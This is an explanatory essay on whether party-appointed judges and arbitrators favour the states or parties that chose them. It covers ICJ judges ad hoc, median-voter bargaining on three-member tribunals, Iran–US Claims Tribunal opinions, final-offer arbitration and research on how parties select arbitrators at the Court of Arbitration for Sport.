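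## Do judges ad hoc at the International Court of Justice vote for the states that appoint them?

Arbitrators vote in private, but the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, now publishes how each judge voted. The United Nations elects the Court's fifteen judges to nine-year terms, and no two may share a nationality. A state that appears before the Court can often add a judge of its own choice, called a judge ad hoc, who sits for that case only. The Court's records therefore show how these appointees vote even when they agree with the other judges, while a count of dissents would leave those votes out.

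### A judge for one case

Article 31 of the Court's Statute lets a state appoint a judge ad hoc if no judge hearing the case has its nationality. If Norway sues Peru while a Norwegian sits on the Court and no Peruvian does, the Norwegian judge stays and Peru may appoint a judge. If neither country had a national on the bench, each could appoint one, and the bench would grow to seventeen. States that the Court considers "in the same interest" must share one appointment (Brower and Lando 2020, *Judges ad hoc of the International Court of Justice*).

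Peru may choose a foreigner or no one. Any judge it chooses must make the same solemn declaration of impartiality in open court as an elected judge, and then has an equal vote.

The ten jurists who drafted the Statute of the Court's predecessor in 1920 considered having judges withdraw from cases involving their own countries, according to Kirchmair (2022), in *Moving the International Court of Justice from Bilateralism*. Albert de Lapradelle wanted an adviser to replace the national judge, because he feared that a judge ad hoc would record his disapproval of every judgment against his country. Bernard Loder, later that court's first president, objected that judges chosen by the parties belonged in arbitration. Elihu Root, who had sat for the United States on the Alaska boundary tribunal, answered that a mere adviser would satisfy neither the great powers nor the small ones.

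The drafters kept the national judges and let the other side add one. Making national judges withdraw would also have made the two sides equal, but in *Speech of Judge Joan E. Donoghue* (2022), the Court's then president argues that the drafters mainly wanted states to trust the Court enough to use it. In Root's words, a state would know that there was "at least one person upon the Court who is able to understand them".

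Their report denied that judges would favour their own countries. Within eight years, a committee of the court's judges wrote that no influence on men was "more powerful, more pervasive, or more subtle" than national allegiance.

Kirchmair proposes a return to withdrawal and asks judges to step aside voluntarily when their own country is a party. He thinks this would also stop the other side from naming a judge. But Article 31 lets both sides name one when neither has a national on the bench, and Brower and Lando list several cases in which an elected judge withdrew and the judge's country appointed someone else. Voluntary withdrawal would probably produce more judges ad hoc unless the rule also changed.

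### What Lauterpacht thought the job was

In 1993 Bosnia and Herzegovina, which had accused Yugoslavia of genocide, appointed the British lawyer Elihu Lauterpacht as its judge ad hoc. He wrote in a separate opinion that a judge ad hoc must be impartial but also has a "special obligation" to the appointing state. He must ensure, as far as is reasonable, that the other judges fully appreciate every relevant argument in its favour, and any opinion he writes should reflect those arguments. He need not accept them, so he remains free to vote either way.

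Donoghue says that if the judges are about to decide that exhibit 123 proves one state's point, the judge ad hoc appointed by the other state can remind them of exhibit 456. Rogers sees a similar role for party-appointed arbitrators, comparing them to a devil's advocate. But Donoghue warns that a judge ad hoc who constantly takes the floor for the appointing state will lose credibility.

Thomas Buergenthal, a former member of the Court, thought a party's lawyers were responsible for making sure the judges understood its arguments. Lauterpacht's father, Hersch, also a former judge there, saw "a level of unreality" in the claim that the Court needed national judges for this purpose. The best reply is that lawyers cannot correct a misunderstanding that arises after they have left the courtroom. Still, a judge ad hoc who did only what the younger Lauterpacht described would press the state's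 arguments but vote for it about as often as the other judges did.

### How they vote

Judges ad hoc vote for their states far more often than that. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, studied the Court's record from 1946 to March 2004. They counted a judge as favouring the applicant, the state that brought the case, if the judge joined a decision for that state or dissented because the decision gave it too little. Kirchmair reprints their figures, which come from 76 cases.

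| Judges | Voted for their own side when it was the applicant | Voted for their own side when it was the respondent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected judges whose country was a party | 15 of 18 | 34 of 38 | 49 of 56 (88%) |
| Judges ad hoc | 57 of 63 | 37 of 41 | 94 of 104 (90%) |

Judges with no tie to either side voted for the applicant 51% of the time and for the respondent 49%. These figures provide a baseline, though they don't by themselves show that the judges were fair. In a case with one judge from each side, only one state can win, so if those judges voted like their colleagues, they would support their own states about half the time on average.

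Kirchmair also cites very similar results for 2005 to 2016. The Court decided 18 cases on their substance, and 29 of the 33 judges ad hoc who sat in them (88%) voted for the state that had appointed them. The other four voted against the appointing state on the main claim, but each time the Court was unanimous. In 2008, for example, France's judge ad hoc, Gilbert Guillaume, joined his fifteen colleagues in finding that France had breached a treaty with Djibouti.

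Adam Smith, whose rival study Kirchmair discusses, thought critics had exaggerated the problem, because a judge may side with his own country after detached legal reasoning. That is possible in any single case, but it explains the whole record poorly, since detached reasoning should lead judges ad hoc to vote against the states that appointed them much more often than one time in ten.

The figures have limits. In a 2004 draft of their study, *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?*, Posner and de Figueiredo acknowledge that states may settle the easy disputes and leave the Court those in which the law is unsettled. A judge's leaning would matter most in such cases. Posner and de Figueiredo also could not tell whether emotional ties, career hopes or careful selection of judges explained the votes.

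### Is it nationality or appointment?

In Posner and de Figueiredo's figures, elected judges supported their own countries almost as often as judges ad hoc supported the states that had appointed them. No party had picked the elected judges for the case, so appointment by a party can't fully explain why judges ad hoc side with the states that appoint them. Smith found a wider gap in cases up to 2000, with elected judges supporting their own countries 70% of the time and judges ad hoc supporting their appointing states 89% of the time. Kirchmair finds Smith's method less convincing, but if Smith is right, being chosen for the case adds a good deal to the effect of national loyalty.

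National loyalty can't be the whole explanation either. According to Donoghue, more than 80% of the judges ad hoc in cases that began between 1946 and 1955 were nationals of the appointing state, compared with 18% in those from 2012 to 2021. She thinks states have learned that they gain little from a reliable vote and now look for people whom the other judges will respect.

Support for the appointing state was still 88% between 2005 and 2016, even as states turned to foreign judges. If patriotism had produced the earlier votes, support should have fallen. The periods only partly overlap and there were only 33 judges, but respected foreigners seem to favour the appointing state about as much as its own citizens did. Selection and affiliation are more likely than patriotism to explain why a foreigner would do so.

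Brower and Lando are more favourable to the practice. Charles Brower, the arbitrator known for his dissents, has been a judge ad hoc, and Massimo Lando was a legal officer at the Court when their article appeared. They argue that judges ad hoc make the Court as a whole look more impartial. States increasingly appoint former elected judges, and some judges ad hoc later win election to the Court, including five who did so within three years of the end of their cases. A judge ad hoc who hopes to be elected needs votes from many governments, and so has a reason not to look like an advocate for the one that made the appointment.

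This argument concerns how states see the Court, so the voting figures do not refute it. Peru may well trust a bench of sixteen more if it chose one of the judges. But Norway has to accept that judge too, and it has good reason, based on past votes, to expect the judge to side with Peru.

### Judge Barak's six votes

South Africa sued Israel in December 2023, alleging that Israel was breaching the Genocide Convention in Gaza. Neither country had a national on the Court. South Africa appointed Dikgang Moseneke, its former deputy chief justice, and Israel appointed Aharon Barak, a former president of its Supreme Court. On 26 January 2024 the seventeen judges voted on six temporary orders to Israel.

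| What Israel had to do | Vote | Barak |
|---|---|---|
| Take all measures in its power to prevent genocidal acts | 15–2 | Against |
| Ensure that its military committed no such acts | 15–2 | Against |
| Prevent and punish public incitement to genocide | 16–1 | For |
| Enable humanitarian aid to reach Gaza | 16–1 | For |
| Prevent the destruction of evidence | 15–2 | Against |
| Report to the Court within a month | 15–2 | Against |

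Moseneke voted for all six orders. Julia Sebutinde, an elected judge from Uganda, voted against all six, so on incitement and aid Barak, Israel's appointee, was less favourable to Israel than a judge with no tie to either side. Barak said he supported the order on incitement in the hope of reducing tensions, and the order on aid out of humanitarian conviction. He also argued at length that the laws of war, rather than the Genocide Convention, were the right framework for judging the conflict. To that extent, he fits Lauterpacht's description of a judge who sets out the appointing state's case and still votes against it on some points.

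A study that gives each judge one vote per case would probably record Barak as voting for Israel. In their draft, Posner and de Figueiredo checked for split votes like his, and suspected that some judges concede minor issues to hide their bias. Respondents' judges supported their own state in 85% of cases but on only 80% of issues. Applicants' judges did so in 77% of cases and on 85% of issues. This is weak evidence of concealment, because the same pattern could appear if every judge voted sincerely. An applicant usually has to win on every issue to win the case, while a respondent can win it on one.

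### Russia's judge and the missing declaration

A later dispute concerned whether a judge ad hoc could vote at all. Two days after Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine brought a case over Russia's allegations that Ukraine had committed genocide. On 5 December 2025 the Court admitted Russia's counter-claims by eleven votes to four. The term of Russia's elected judge had ended in February 2024, so Russia had appointed Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov as judge ad hoc. Ukraine had appointed Yves Daudet.

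The Court had decided the question without a hearing, so Tuzmukhamedov had not yet made his solemn declaration in open court. In *The Allegations of Genocide Case and Russia's Judge Ad Hoc*, a post on EJIL: Talk!, Miłosz Gapsa argues that the Statute requires judges to make the declaration before they take up any duties. Tuzmukhamedov had made one for another case, but the Court's rules require a new one for each case. Gapsa points out that the Court could have held a special sitting, as it had for other judges.

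Readers replied with earlier examples of the practice, including Italy's judge ad hoc in 2010 and Australia's in 2013. One reader argued that excluding a judge who has not made the declaration would disadvantage the appointing state, because the other side's judge could still vote. That is a good reason to want both judges present, but it doesn't explain why the Court could not have arranged a short sitting for the declaration first. Gapsa accepted that the practice was not new but still thought it contrary to the Statute.

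Tuzmukhamedov's participation did not decide the result. If he was in the majority, the vote without him would have been ten to four.

### When one vote matters

A partisan vote is less likely to change the result on a large bench than on a tribunal of three. Donoghue calls a single guaranteed vote "of very limited value". In the reinsurance example, the side with the only partisan on a panel of three won evenly balanced cases three times in four. On the same assumptions, it would win about 60% of them on a bench of seventeen. If both appointees are partisans, the other fifteen judges decide the case.

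But the Court sometimes divides evenly. In 1966 it split seven to seven on a claim by Ethiopia and Liberia against South Africa's rule over what is now Namibia, and the president's casting vote decided the case for South Africa. South Africa's judge ad hoc had voted for South Africa. Ethiopia and Liberia had to share one judge ad hoc, because the Court had found that they were in the same interest, and he voted for them. If each had been free to name a judge, they would probably have won by eight votes to seven.

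The result usually depends on the judges whom neither side appointed, and they may have leanings of their own. Posner and de Figueiredo found strong evidence that judges favour states about as wealthy as their own, and weaker evidence that they favour states with a similar political system. They found little or no sign of regional or military loyalties, but Chang's *Birds of a Feather* (2017) found both in votes from 1946 to 2015.

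Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, compared judges' votes up to January 2023 with their countries' votes in the UN General Assembly. Judges whose countries were further apart in the Assembly were more likely to disagree at the Court, and the main division was between pro-Western and anti-Western positions. Judges from more pro-Western countries were less likely to favour anti-Western states. Dyevre included only non-unanimous votes, so the results don't measure how often judges disagree.

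A judge ad hoc can do little about such a division. In 2016 the Court dismissed a claim by the Marshall Islands that Britain had failed to pursue nuclear disarmament. The judges split eight to eight on whether a legal dispute existed, and the president, who was French, broke the tie in Britain's favour. Six of the eight judges who found no dispute came from countries with nuclear weapons, as Kirchmair also notes. The vote of the Marshall Islands' judge ad hoc offset only one of those six, the British judge's.

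### Seventeen judges and three arbitrators

Parties have much less influence over who decides their case at the Court than in arbitration. Norway and Peru would choose at most two of seventeen judges and, unlike the companies in the crane dispute, would have no influence over who presides.

The size of the bench may also affect how often appointees disagree openly. In 17 of the 18 cases from 2005 to 2016, both sides had a judge, either elected or ad hoc. The losing side's judge voted against the majority on the main claim in 13 of those 17 cases, or about three-quarters. In van den Berg's sample of investment awards, only about 22% came with a separate opinion from a party-appointed arbitrator.

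Some of that difference may come from the cases, because disputes over borders or wars can divide judges more sharply than contract disputes. But the Court can form a majority without the losing state's judge, so that judge has little to offer in return for a compromise. Tan, by contrast, needs the vote of either Dahl or Rojas.

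## How does the presiding arbitrator decide between two party appointees?

Dahl and Rojas also need Tan's vote, because they are unlikely to agree with each other. Suppose the crane contract had been much larger and Halvorsen had claimed $100 million. After the hearing, Rojas thinks Costa Verde owes $20 million, Tan thinks $55 million and Dahl thinks $80 million. If each votes for the proposal closest to their own figure, the tribunal will settle on $55 million. Rojas and Tan would vote down $60 million, and Tan and Dahl would vote down $50 million. Dahl and Rojas cannot outvote Tan together, because one wants a lower award than $55 million and the other wants a higher one.

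Economists call someone in Tan's position the median voter, the member with equal numbers of colleagues on either side. *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making* (2016), a mathematical paper, describes majority rule as a series of rounds in which members propose alternatives to the current option. In the groups of three it models, the process settles on the median. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) also finds that when a committee votes on an outsider's offers, the median voter decides whether an offer passes, even if the outsider does not know what the members want.

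In this model an extreme appointee achieves no more than a mildly favourable one. If Dahl wanted to award the full $100 million and Rojas nothing, the tribunal would still award $55 million. But the model assumes that Dahl will sign that award if he can't get more, and he might refuse.

### When no two arbitrators agree

Suppose Dahl will not sign for less than $70 million and Rojas will not sign for more than $30 million. Tan's options depend on the arbitration rules. Under the 2021 UNCITRAL rules, a majority must make any award, and the presiding arbitrator may decide alone only on questions of procedure. Tan therefore has to keep deliberating or change her figure to win a second vote, and Dahl's figure is closer to hers than Rojas's is. The UNCITRAL Model Law also requires a majority unless the parties agree otherwise.

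The ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026), which apply to cases begun since 1 June 2026, also call for a majority decision first. If there is no majority, the president "shall make the award alone". Tan could then award $55 million herself, so Dahl would gain nothing by refusing to sign.

In September 2007, UNCITRAL considered adopting the ICC's approach, which lets the presiding arbitrator decide alone when the tribunal has no majority. According to UNCITRAL's *Report of the Working Group on Arbitration and Conciliation* (2007), supporters of the change argued that two appointees could each defend an unreasonable position and force the presiding arbitrator to join one of them. They pointed out that the London, Stockholm, Swiss and Chinese institutions already had such a rule.

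Opponents replied that parties would find one person's award harder to accept and that the change would give the presiding arbitrator too much power. They also thought the change implied that party appointees were less neutral than the presiding arbitrator, although all three had to declare their independence. The delegates left the question open at that session, but the 2021 text still requires a majority for an award.

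One argument in that debate was that presiding arbitrators had rarely, if ever, used the power to decide alone. But the power can have an effect without being used. An appointee who knows Tan can ignore him has good reason to sign her award, perhaps in return for a small change, and then she doesn't need to decide alone.

Even where the rules require a majority, refusing to sign is less effective than it seems. Rojas would rather sign for $55 million than watch Tan join Dahl at $70 million. If she tells Tan so, Dahl has to lower his figure or be left out, which brings the award back towards $55 million. If she instead refuses to sign any award against Costa Verde, Tan can form a majority only with Dahl, and the two of them must bargain over the range between $55 million and $80 million.

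### The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal

Some American arbitrators on the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague recorded what this kind of bargaining was like. The tribunal was set up under the 1981 agreements that ended the hostage crisis at the American embassy in Tehran. It hears claims by each country's nationals against the other government, and disputes between the two governments. Each government appoints three of its nine members. Most cases go to a chamber with one American, one Iranian and a president from a third country. The tribunal uses a modified version of the UNCITRAL rules, which requires two of the three to agree.

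In 1983 one chamber decided a claim by Economy Forms, an American manufacturer. An Iranian customer had ordered concrete moulds to its own specifications and then refused to pay for them. The American member was Howard Holtzmann, who had led the committee behind the 1977 American code. In *Concurring Opinion of Howard M. Holtzmann* (1983), he calculated that the company should receive about $2.77 million. The tribunal awarded it $1.5 million, a sum it said it had fixed "equitably", and showed no calculation.

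Holtzmann signed the award anyway because he thought that "something is better than nothing". The Iranian member had dissented, so there would have been no award without Holtzmann's vote. Four months had passed since the hearing closed, and seven other cases were waiting for a decision from the same chamber.

He faced the same choice that December in a case about an American company's housing project near Tehran. In a second *Concurring Opinion of Howard M. Holtzmann* (1983), he joined "with reluctance" in finding that Iran had expropriated the project, although he thought the expropriation had happened months before the date in the award. When the tribunal fixed the compensation in 1987, he objected in *Concurring Opinion of Judge Holtzman* (1987) that it had cut its own expert's valuation without good reason and set the interest rate too low. He joined that award too, because otherwise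 the tribunal could not have issued one.

In the crane example, Tan had to change position. In these cases the party appointee gave way, probably because delay hurts the claimant more, since the respondent keeps its money until there is an award. An appointee who sympathises with the claimant may therefore be readier to accept a low figure than the respondent's appointee is to accept a high one. If so, a strict majority rule gives respondents a slight advantage.

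The opinions can't establish this, because they give only Holtzmann's side of the bargaining. The president may have started well below $1.5 million and moved up to reach agreement with him. An appointee also has some reason to tell the party that appointed him that he wanted more for it, even when he got it a good result.

American members also sometimes gave way when the United States was the respondent. In 2000 the full tribunal decided Iran's complaint that the United States had failed to freeze assets belonging to the former Shah's family. Mosk (2000), in *Separate Opinion of Richard M. Mosk*, disagreed with several findings against his own country but joined "in order to form a majority so that an Award can be rendered". Four other members each agreed with some parts of the award and dissented from others. Mosk thought his vote was necessary because he objected to letting a different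 majority support each part.

To illustrate his objection, suppose each crane in the original dispute accounts for $6 million of the $12 million claim. Dahl thinks Costa Verde must pay for both, Tan thinks it must pay only for the first, and Rojas thinks it must pay only for the second. If they vote crane by crane, Costa Verde loses both votes two to one and must pay $12 million, even though two of the three arbitrators think it owes only $6 million. The median voter controls the result when all the possible awards lie on a single scale. When there are several issues, the result can depend on how the tribunal divides them up, and Dahl and Rojas may be able to trade one issue for another without Tan.

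### Do arbitrators split the difference?

*Putting the Baby to Rest*, an article in a Columbia law journal, found few compromise awards in its data. They were somewhat more likely when two companies sued each other than when one party was a consumer, but they were rare even then. Many company lawyers nevertheless believe that tribunals end up in the middle. The article cites a 2011 study by the research organisation RAND in which 70% of respondents agreed that arbitrators "split the baby".

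The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) have published the best-known figures. Their 2018 study covered 2,547 disputes between businesses in which arbitrators had ruled on a claim for money in 2017, according to *Alternative Dispute Resolution (ADR)*, a CCBJ article for corporate lawyers. AAA-ICDR reports that only 5.5% of the awards fell between 41% and 60% of the amount claimed, and that more than 37% of claimants received between nothing and 40% of their claim, which leaves about 57% who received more than 60%. It adds that five earlier studies over 18 years had similar results.

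If awards had been spread evenly between nothing and the full claim, about 20% would have fallen in that middle range. The study is therefore good evidence against a habit of cutting claims in half. But the association sells arbitration and has used the results to reassure potential customers. The headline figure also covers business disputes in general, including those decided by a single arbitrator, who has no colleagues to bargain with, so it is much weaker evidence about tribunals with two party appointees.

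The size of an award is also a poor test of whether the arbitrators compromised. If Tan cuts a $12 million award to $10 million to get Rojas's signature, Halvorsen still receives 83% of its claim, and the study would count this as a clear win. In the $100 million version, an award of $55 million would count as a midrange result even though Tan thought that amount was right.

An award of half the claim can follow directly from the evidence. If bad welding broke one crane and poor maintenance broke the other, Costa Verde owes $6 million of the $12 million. The tribunal might also find that half of a claim came too late, or that the claimant had asked for twice what it could prove, which a company has reason to do if it expects arbitrators to halve its claim.

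Van den Berg, who counted the dissents in investment cases, published an article in Spanish in 2013 whose title translates as "Splitting the baby: realities, myths and ethics". The ethical question about such compromises is whether the arbitrators can give honest reasons for their figure. Economy Forms received about 49% of the $3.08 million it claimed from its customer. That percentage alone is weak evidence of a compromise, and the award looks like one mainly because the tribunal did not show how it reached the sum.

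### Choosing one side's figure

In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a figure and the tribunal must choose one of the two unchanged, so it cannot split the difference. *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (2015) traces the idea to a 1966 proposal by Stevens. On this view, "the best arbitration mechanism is that which is used least often", and the procedure is meant to frighten the parties into settling.

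Farber and Bazerman gave practising arbitrators 25 hypothetical cases. The answers fitted a simple model in which the arbitrator decides what award would be appropriate and then picks the closer offer. If Halvorsen asks for $80 million and Costa Verde offers $20 million, Tan, who favours $55 million, will choose Halvorsen's figure. Costa Verde would win by offering $40 million instead, but Halvorsen could beat that by asking for $65 million. Neither company knows Tan's figure, so both have a reason to make moderate offers.

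Ordinary arbitration may encourage the parties to take extreme positions. *Arbitrator Decision Making* (1983) presents a model in which the award can depend partly on the parties' offers, and when it does, an extreme offer may pull the award towards it. A National Academy of Arbitrators paper describes some labour boards where each side takes an extreme position to leave its own appointee room to bargain in private.

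Final offers also prevent deadlock, because three arbitrators choosing between two figures always produce a majority. Dahl cannot demand a higher award in return for his signature. He votes for Halvorsen's figure, Rojas votes for Costa Verde's, and Tan decides.

This certainty can make the award less accurate. With offers of $20 million and $80 million, Costa Verde has to pay $25 million more than Tan thinks it owes. If the tribunal must accept one side's whole package, it cannot hold Costa Verde liable for just one crane unless one of the companies proposed that.

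### How far do two partisans cancel out?

The table again covers the $100 million claim in ordinary arbitration, assuming that each arbitrator votes for the proposal closest to their own view and that nobody refuses to sign the award.

| Situation | Rojas favours | Tan favours | Dahl favours | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moderate partisans | $20m | $55m | $80m | $55m |
| Two extreme partisans | $0 | $55m | $100m | $55m |
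| Only Dahl is partisan | $60m | $55m | $80m | $60m |
| Dahl is more persuasive than Rojas | $20m | $65m | $80m | $65m |

The first two rows show that opposed partisans' votes cancel out completely, however extreme the partisans are.

In the third row, Rojas has no loyalty to Costa Verde and thinks it owes $60 million, which makes her the median voter. Whenever Dahl asks for more than both of his colleagues think is owed, the award will be the higher of their two honest figures. Here Costa Verde pays $5 million more than it would have if Rojas had been a partisan. The ICC's rule would not help Costa Verde, because Dahl and Rojas form a majority without the president.

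In the fourth row, Dahl's arguments have raised Tan's figure by $15 million and Rojas's have lowered it by only $5 million, so the award rises by the $10 million difference. If this is only because Dahl had the better evidence, the tribunal has worked as it should. But he may also be quicker, more senior or better liked than Rojas, in which case Halvorsen gains $10 million for reasons unrelated to the cranes. Parties therefore have good reason to look for arbitrators whom their colleagues respect, as Mourre says they do, though some parties may be better at finding them than others.

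Rogers quotes the arbitrator Yves Derains, who wrote that arbitrators too often favour the party that appointed them. Some endorse everything the party argues. More rarely, an arbitrator who thinks the party's lawyers are doing badly will suggest "creative and favorable solutions" of his own. Tan can easily discount endorsements, because she has already heard those arguments from the lawyers. Dahl's own suggestions are harder to discount, because only Rojas is in the room to answer them and Costa Verde's lawyers may never learn that Dahl made them.

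## Can a party gain by choosing an arbitrator, or an AI model, from its record?

Halvorsen's lawyers want an arbitrator whom Tan will respect and who is likely to see the dispute their client's way. They may not ask candidates how they would decide it, so they have to predict that from each candidate's record. They read candidates' published awards, dissents and articles, and they call colleagues who have appeared before them. Rao (2019), in *Empirical Essays on the Institutional Design of Investor-State Dispute Settlement*, cites a 2010 survey in which 58% of respondents considered prior experience of arbitration a key factor in choosing an arbitrator.

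Because most commercial awards are confidential, the best collection of them may be in the files of a law firm that has handled many cases. Rogers notes that large firms can have hundreds of past awards from their own disputes. A company in its first arbitration has no access to such a collection unless it hires one of those firms.

Rogers tried to narrow this gap with Arbitrator Intelligence, a service meant to collect information about how arbitrators had handled earlier cases and supply it to people choosing one. Graham (2018), in *Arbitrator Intelligence*, wrote about the service under a headline with the phrase "from intuition to data". But better data will make appointments fairer only if both sides can use it equally well, and the best evidence on that comes from sport.

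### Choosing arbitrators in sport

The Court of Arbitration for Sport, in Lausanne, hears disputes such as an athlete's appeal against a doping ban. Under its *Code of Sports-related Arbitration* (2025), the court can hear a dispute involving a federation only if the federation's rules or a specific agreement provide for this. Many international federations have such rules. In an appeal before three arbitrators, each side appoints one and an official of the court appoints the panel's president.

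The parties must choose from a closed list, which usually has 300 to 400 names. Researchers therefore know who else a party could have appointed, which they can't know when parties may choose almost anyone. Results are also easy to measure, because an appeal either changes the original decision or doesn't.

Johan Lindholm of Umeå University used these advantages in a 2025 study in *Arbitration International*. He collected 1,471 awards from 1986 to 2022, which he estimates is slightly more than half of all awards of this kind. He counted an appeal as a win for the applicant, the side that brought it, if the tribunal overturned any part of the decision, so an athlete whose four-year ban was cut to three years counts as a winner. Applicants won 51% of the time.

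Lindholm first asked whether experience helps. Of the 688 people who have ever been on the court's list, 24 received half of all appointments. He called arbitrators "super-arbitrators" if, when a party appointed them, they belonged to the small group that had received at least half of the earlier appointments given to people then on the list.

| Applicant's appointee | Respondent's appointee | Appeals the applicant won |
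|---|---|---|
| Super-arbitrator | Someone else | 59% |
| Super-arbitrator | Super-arbitrator | 51% |
| Someone else | Either | 48% |

Lindholm still found that appointing a super-arbitrator helped either side after he controlled for the type of case, the year and whether a sports body had brought the appeal. He puts the gain for applicants at about 30%, but that seems to be an increase in the odds of winning, not the probability. His coefficient of 0.27 would raise an even chance of winning to about 57%. That is still a useful advantage, since the party only has to pick a different name from the same list.

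He expected an experienced president to be harder to sway, but found that a super-arbitrator's advantage was about the same whoever presided.

### Arbitrators whose records match

The study also tested whether parties gain from an arbitrator's views. For every arbitrator on the list, Lindholm calculated how often the tribunals they had sat on upheld or increased a punishment. He assumed that an athlete facing a ban would want an arbitrator with a lenient record and that the body imposing it would want a tough one. He also calculated how often each arbitrator's earlier cases had favoured sports bodies over athletes and clubs.

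Both measures predicted results. On the first measure, the middle half of applicants' appointees scored between 0.35 and 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match with the applicant's interests. Lindholm's coefficient implies that moving from the bottom of that range to the top would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 71%.

That probably overstates the effect of the choice itself. If the World Anti-Doping Agency appeals only when an athlete's ban is plainly too short, it will usually win, and an arbitrator it often appoints will build up a record of tough decisions. When it appoints the same person in its next strong case, it will probably win again, even if that arbitrator has no influence on the others. Allowing for who brought the appeal removes part of this problem, but the study doesn't directly measure how strong each case was. The scores also reflect the decisions of whole tribunals, so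 an arbitrator may have a tough record because of two tough colleagues.

Lindholm's results show that a party can gain from the selection effect alone, by finding an arbitrator who already leans its way. He says they neither support nor dismiss the idea that arbitrators favour the party that appointed them, so even if the figure is right, it doesn't show such favouritism.

### Are some parties better at choosing?

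About three-quarters of the parties in Lindholm's data appeared only once. FIFA, football's world governing body, appeared 358 times and the World Anti-Doping Agency 147 times. International sports bodies like these won 83% of the appeals they brought, while other applicants won 47%.

They were also more likely to appoint super-arbitrators, and their appointees' records matched their interests more closely. Other parties could improve their chances of getting a super-arbitrator by hiring more lawyers, or more experienced ones, but this didn't help them find arbitrators with better-matched views. Parties that had appeared more often themselves found better matches, perhaps because they had seen more arbitrators at work.

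The court publishes its awards unless both parties want them kept confidential, so an athlete's lawyer can read many of the same decisions as FIFA's lawyers. If FIFA still chooses arbitrators better, a service that only made more awards available might not close the gap. Similarly, customers and brokerage firms in American securities arbitration receive the same randomly generated list of candidates, but the firms appear to know more about them and to end up with friendlier arbitrators.

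It is less clear how much of the sports bodies' success comes from better matching. On a scale from 0 to 1, their appointees' records matched their interests more closely by about 0.04 on discipline and about 0.10 on the measure of sympathy for sports bodies. By the study's estimates of how much a match helps, those differences would raise a 50% chance of winning to only about 52% or 53%. When Lindholm took the match in views into account, the sports bodies' advantage shrank but did not disappear. Most of the advantage probably has other causes, such as stronger cases or rules the sports bodies wrote themselves.

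Lindholm concludes that the court should abolish party appointment. The size of the effect is a fairly weak reason for doing so, but he has a better one, which is that the athletes don't freely consent. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights held that the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had not freely accepted arbitration, because refusing it would have ended her professional career. Defenders of party appointment therefore can't argue that she agreed to the system.

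The list of arbitrators may matter more than either side's choice from it, because an athlete who chooses well may still have few sympathetic people to choose from. The council that decides who is on the list gets its members, directly or indirectly, from the Olympic movement and the international federations. Two judges in Pechstein's case called this link between the council and the sports bodies "worrying".

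### Investors, states and the ninety-day deadline

In investment arbitration, governments may be worse than investors at choosing arbitrators. Traxler (2023), in *Pro-claimant bias in arbitrator selection*, interviewed 48 practitioners and concluded that states struggle to keep up with investors. He found that good lawyers now consider more than how often investors or states have appointed a candidate. They particularly want to know whether the candidate can influence the other two arbitrators, which is consistent with the advantage that super-arbitrators seem to bring in sports arbitration.

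Researching arbitrators takes time. Rao explains that under the rules of the World Bank's centre, the parties have 90 days to form a tribunal after the centre registers a case, unless they agree otherwise. A mining company that sues Peru decides when to file and can spend months studying arbitrators beforehand. Peru may first have to find the money for a law firm and get several ministries to approve it.

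According to Traxler, states in this position often make one of four mistakes. They appoint a famous jurist with little experience of investment cases, a famous arbitrator who tends to favour investors, or a famous arbitrator who has publicly taken an entrenched position, or they leave the choice to an appointing authority. A state that appoints a well-known supporter of investors probably had enough information about that person, so states may lack time and advice more than data.

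Traxler relied on what practitioners told him, which can't show how many cases states lost as a result. In *Winning or losing in investor-to-state dispute resolution*, Donaubauer, Neumayer and Nunnenkamp (2018) found that arbitrators' past appointments by investors or states help predict who wins. Their finding is open to the same doubt as the sports study, because parties with strong cases may keep choosing the same people.

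### What a published record does to the arbitrator

Arbitrators know that parties study their records, and this may change how they decide. Klement and Neeman (2013), in *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?*, modelled this mathematically for cases decided by a single arbitrator. In the model, the parties receive three randomly chosen names, and each party can veto one. Klement and Neeman compared what happens when the parties can see the candidates' past decisions, when they can't, and when the arbitrator is chosen at random with no vetoes.

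Suppose Tan has decided three disputes as sole arbitrator, all for the seller and all correctly. In her fourth case, the seller is right again. If future buyers see only that she has ruled for the seller all four times, they may think she favors sellers and veto her. She can protect her career by ruling for the buyer, even though she knows the buyer should lose.

In the model, publishing win/loss ratios therefore helps the parties exclude biased arbitrators, but it also gives unbiased ones a reason to make mistakes on purpose. Klement and Neeman conclude that a balanced record may partly result from such mistakes, so it is weak evidence of fairness. They compare this with earlier work on experts such as doctors and car mechanics, who may avoid recommending something a client needs because it would make them look greedy.

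The danger is greatest when the parties see the results but not the reasons. If Tan's four awards were public, a buyer's lawyer could read them and see that the sellers had deserved to win, which a ratio of results doesn't show.

The model fits Tan better than Dahl or Rojas because she needs both sides' approval and will lose work if either thinks she is biased, while a party appointee needs the approval of only one. A record of finding for sellers might keep Tan from getting her next appointment but help Dahl get his. For party appointees, publishing ratios could as easily reward leaning toward one side as punish it.

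Rao looked for both kinds of behaviour in 500 investment cases that the World Bank's centre registered before 2016. She measured each arbitrator's reputation by comparing how often they had voted for investors with the average at the time, then checked whether that reputation predicted their next vote. Their votes should have become more one-sided if they were building a following among investors or states, and should have gone against their reputations if they were trying to look neutral.

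Arbitrators with a more pro-investor record appeared less likely to vote for the investor in their next case, and the result was statistically significant. But Rao realised that her method would produce this pattern even if reputation had no effect, because it compared each arbitrator's votes with that arbitrator's own average. Suppose an arbitrator votes in four cases, twice for investors and then twice for states. The arbitrator's record looks most favourable to investors just before the votes for states, because the remaining votes have to bring it back to the average for all four cases.

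To see how much of the result this explained, Rao shuffled the order of each arbitrator's votes 1,000 times, which removed any real influence of reputation. The shuffled data showed the same negative pattern, and in 16% of the shuffles it was stronger than in the real data. She found no evidence that arbitrators shaped their votes to win appointments, or that they favoured whoever had appointed them most often in the past.

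This 2019 analysis doesn't support the tendency to vote against reputation that Peinhardt and Miller attribute to a 2021 version of the work. It suggests that arbitrators don't vote to impress future clients, which is encouraging for them, but it also shows how easily a short record can mislead the people who study them.

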